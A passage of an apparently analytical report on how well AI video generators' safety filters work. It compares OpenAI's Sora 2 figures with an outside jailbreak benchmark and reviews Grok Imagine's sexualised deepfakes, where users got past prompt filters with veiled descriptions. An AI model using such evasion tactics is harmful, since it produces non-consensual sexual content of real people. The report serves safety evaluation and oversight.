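| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | No close match |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 92% (violence), 100% (gore) |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 88% (political sensitivity) |
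| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 82% (discrimination) |

The false-alarm rates run from 0.9% to 5.4%. At the rates for violence and gore, the imaginary service with 1,000 unsafe requests in a million would correctly block 951 requests and wrongly block about 30,000. But the harmless videos in OpenAI's test came from prompts written to probe its limits, so they were probably harder to judge than videos from everyday requests.

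### Why did outsiders measure 90.71%?

In outside testing, the attack success rate on Sora 2 was 90.71% across all 14 categories. One sentence in the paper attributes that figure to Kling, but both of its tables list it for Sora 2. Such a high rate is very hard to reconcile with checks that stop at least 95% of unsafe videos.

OpenAI measured the share of unsafe videos that were stopped, while Zou and colleagues measured the share of prompts that ended in a harmful video. This difference makes the conflict between the two figures worse. If the checks stop 95.1% of violent videos, no more than 4.9% of prompts can end in one, even if the generator complies every time.

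The researchers appear to have included refused requests when calculating the ASR; leaving them out would have raised it. They used 50 prompts per category, and all 14 of Sora 2's rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if every prompt counted. Those rates amount to 635 harmful videos from 700 prompts. Unless the researchers resubmitted refused prompts, Sora 2's safeguards stopped at most 65 of the 700, or 9.3%.

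Sora 2 also apparently made harmful videos from prompts that a free toxicity filter would block, since adding one such filter, Toxic-BERT, lowered the attack success rate.

OpenAI's adversarial prompts should be harder to block than the benchmark's plainly worded ones. However, OpenAI tuned its filters and thresholds using what it learned from its testers, then tested the filters on prompts gathered from testers. It doesn't state whether it kept the test prompts separate from the material used for tuning. If it didn't, the filters would look better on those prompts than on new ones.

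The rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. On 50 descriptions from *SafeWatch*, the highest undefended rates were 48% for Seedance and 44% for Hailuo, so Sora 2's rate was at most 44%, less than half its rate on the benchmark. The benchmark's prompts are public, but OpenAI's are private.

GPT-4o judged the outside test, and three human raters reached almost the same result, 91.56%, so a quirk of the automatic judge doesn't explain the difference from OpenAI's results. But both GPT-4o and the raters looked for harm as the benchmark defines it, while OpenAI graded against its own policies. A frightening scene can count as "disturbing content" in the benchmark and still be allowed on Sora.

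This could explain much of the gap in categories such as political sensitivity. I would not expect it to explain the 96% rate for pornography, or Sora 2's 92% rate for public figures, which OpenAI had said it did not support generating from text. Outsiders can compare the written definitions, but to go further, somebody would have to grade the same videos under both.

The main text of the paper names the model but not how the researchers accessed it, which might have been through the app, the API or a reseller. Refusal rates can differ a lot between routes, as they did for DALL-E 3. OpenAI also changed its rules between the system card and the paper's publication in May 2026, so the access dates matter too. The researchers could confirm the route and dates from their records.

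I think that differences in prompts or definitions alone don't explain the discrepancy, and that some of OpenAI's checks were either missing from the route the researchers used or much less effective on their prompts than on OpenAI's own. The published evidence doesn't show which. Outsiders can no longer rerun the test on the Sora app, but OpenAI could still run its checks on the 635 videos if the researchers have kept them.

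The same kind of conflict may exist for Veo 3.1, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.29% in the same test. Google has published no rate to compare with that figure, so the lack of a visible conflict shouldn't count in Google's favour.

On the Chinese services, the ASR varied widely by type of content. For public figures, it was 16% on Kling, 22% on Hailuo and 24% on Seedance, far below the rates on Sora 2 and Veo. For gore, it was between 92% and 100% on all three. Filters that target public figures would produce the low rates in that category, but so would generators that are bad at drawing the people in the benchmark.

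### Sexualised videos on Grok Imagine

In late December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature for altering pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users soon asked it to undress people in photographs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes millions of sexualised images made without consent. X first limited the feature to paying users, then blocked altered images of "real people in revealing clothing" worldwide, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

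xAI announced technical restrictions in January 2026. In June, WIRED looked at hundreds of public links to content made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to a passage quoted by Social Media Today. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the people shown included celebrities and an elected US politician.

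xAI first responded by removing the links that WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), and X deleted some posts for breaking its rules. A long public statement about protecting children followed in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

There is fairly good evidence that Grok's defenses failed at the prompt stage. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users got around the limits by using veiled descriptions instead of direct requests. Prompt filters studied in the research are weak against the same tactic. The finished videos also reached users, but the reports don't establish whether an output check missed them or none existed.

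The material also stayed on public pages until journalists asked about it. This failure came after generation, when a service can still act. OpenAI, for example, scanned everything in Sora's public feed a second time.

Some of this may have been policy rather than malfunction, since a filter can work as its owner intends and still let harm through. Elon Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. Virginia alleges that the company saw a chance to profit from weak safeguards, though this is untested.

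WIRED's count doesn't measure how often Grok's filters fail, because it covers links that users had published and excludes every request that xAI blocked. Canada's privacy commissioner has said there is no evidence yet that the new restrictions work. A watermark would not have helped the women much, since a sexualised video can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### What outsiders can't find out

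The companies name their filters but seldom explain how the filters work. Google's error codes, for instance, do not show how close a request was to the threshold or what would have passed. OpenAI made a rare exception when it published the frame rates for the first Sora's filters.

Anyone testing a service over time may not know when it was updated, because a company can change a threshold without changing the model's name. The model itself can also change without the customer choosing a new version. Since December 3, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to version 1.2, according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

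Google released Genie 4 in November, according to the same notes. It streams video in real time and lets users steer it with new text as it runs. Prompt changes partway through a video were the hardest case for the guard in the streaming study. Google's notes include Genie 4's price and controls, but not how it handles these changes.

Outsiders can estimate false-alarm rates most easily, because they need only harmless prompts and enough money to run them. They have a much harder time telling whether a filter stopped a harmful video or the generator never made one.

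OpenAI has begun to separate these outcomes for still images. In *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 77.0% of prompts meant to produce a violating image led to a safe one on the larger of two models, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that the user would have seen. By these figures, the filters caught about 95% of the unsafe images. The Sora 2 card gives only the percentage of unsafe videos caught, so readers can't tell from it how many prompts would have ended in a harmful video.
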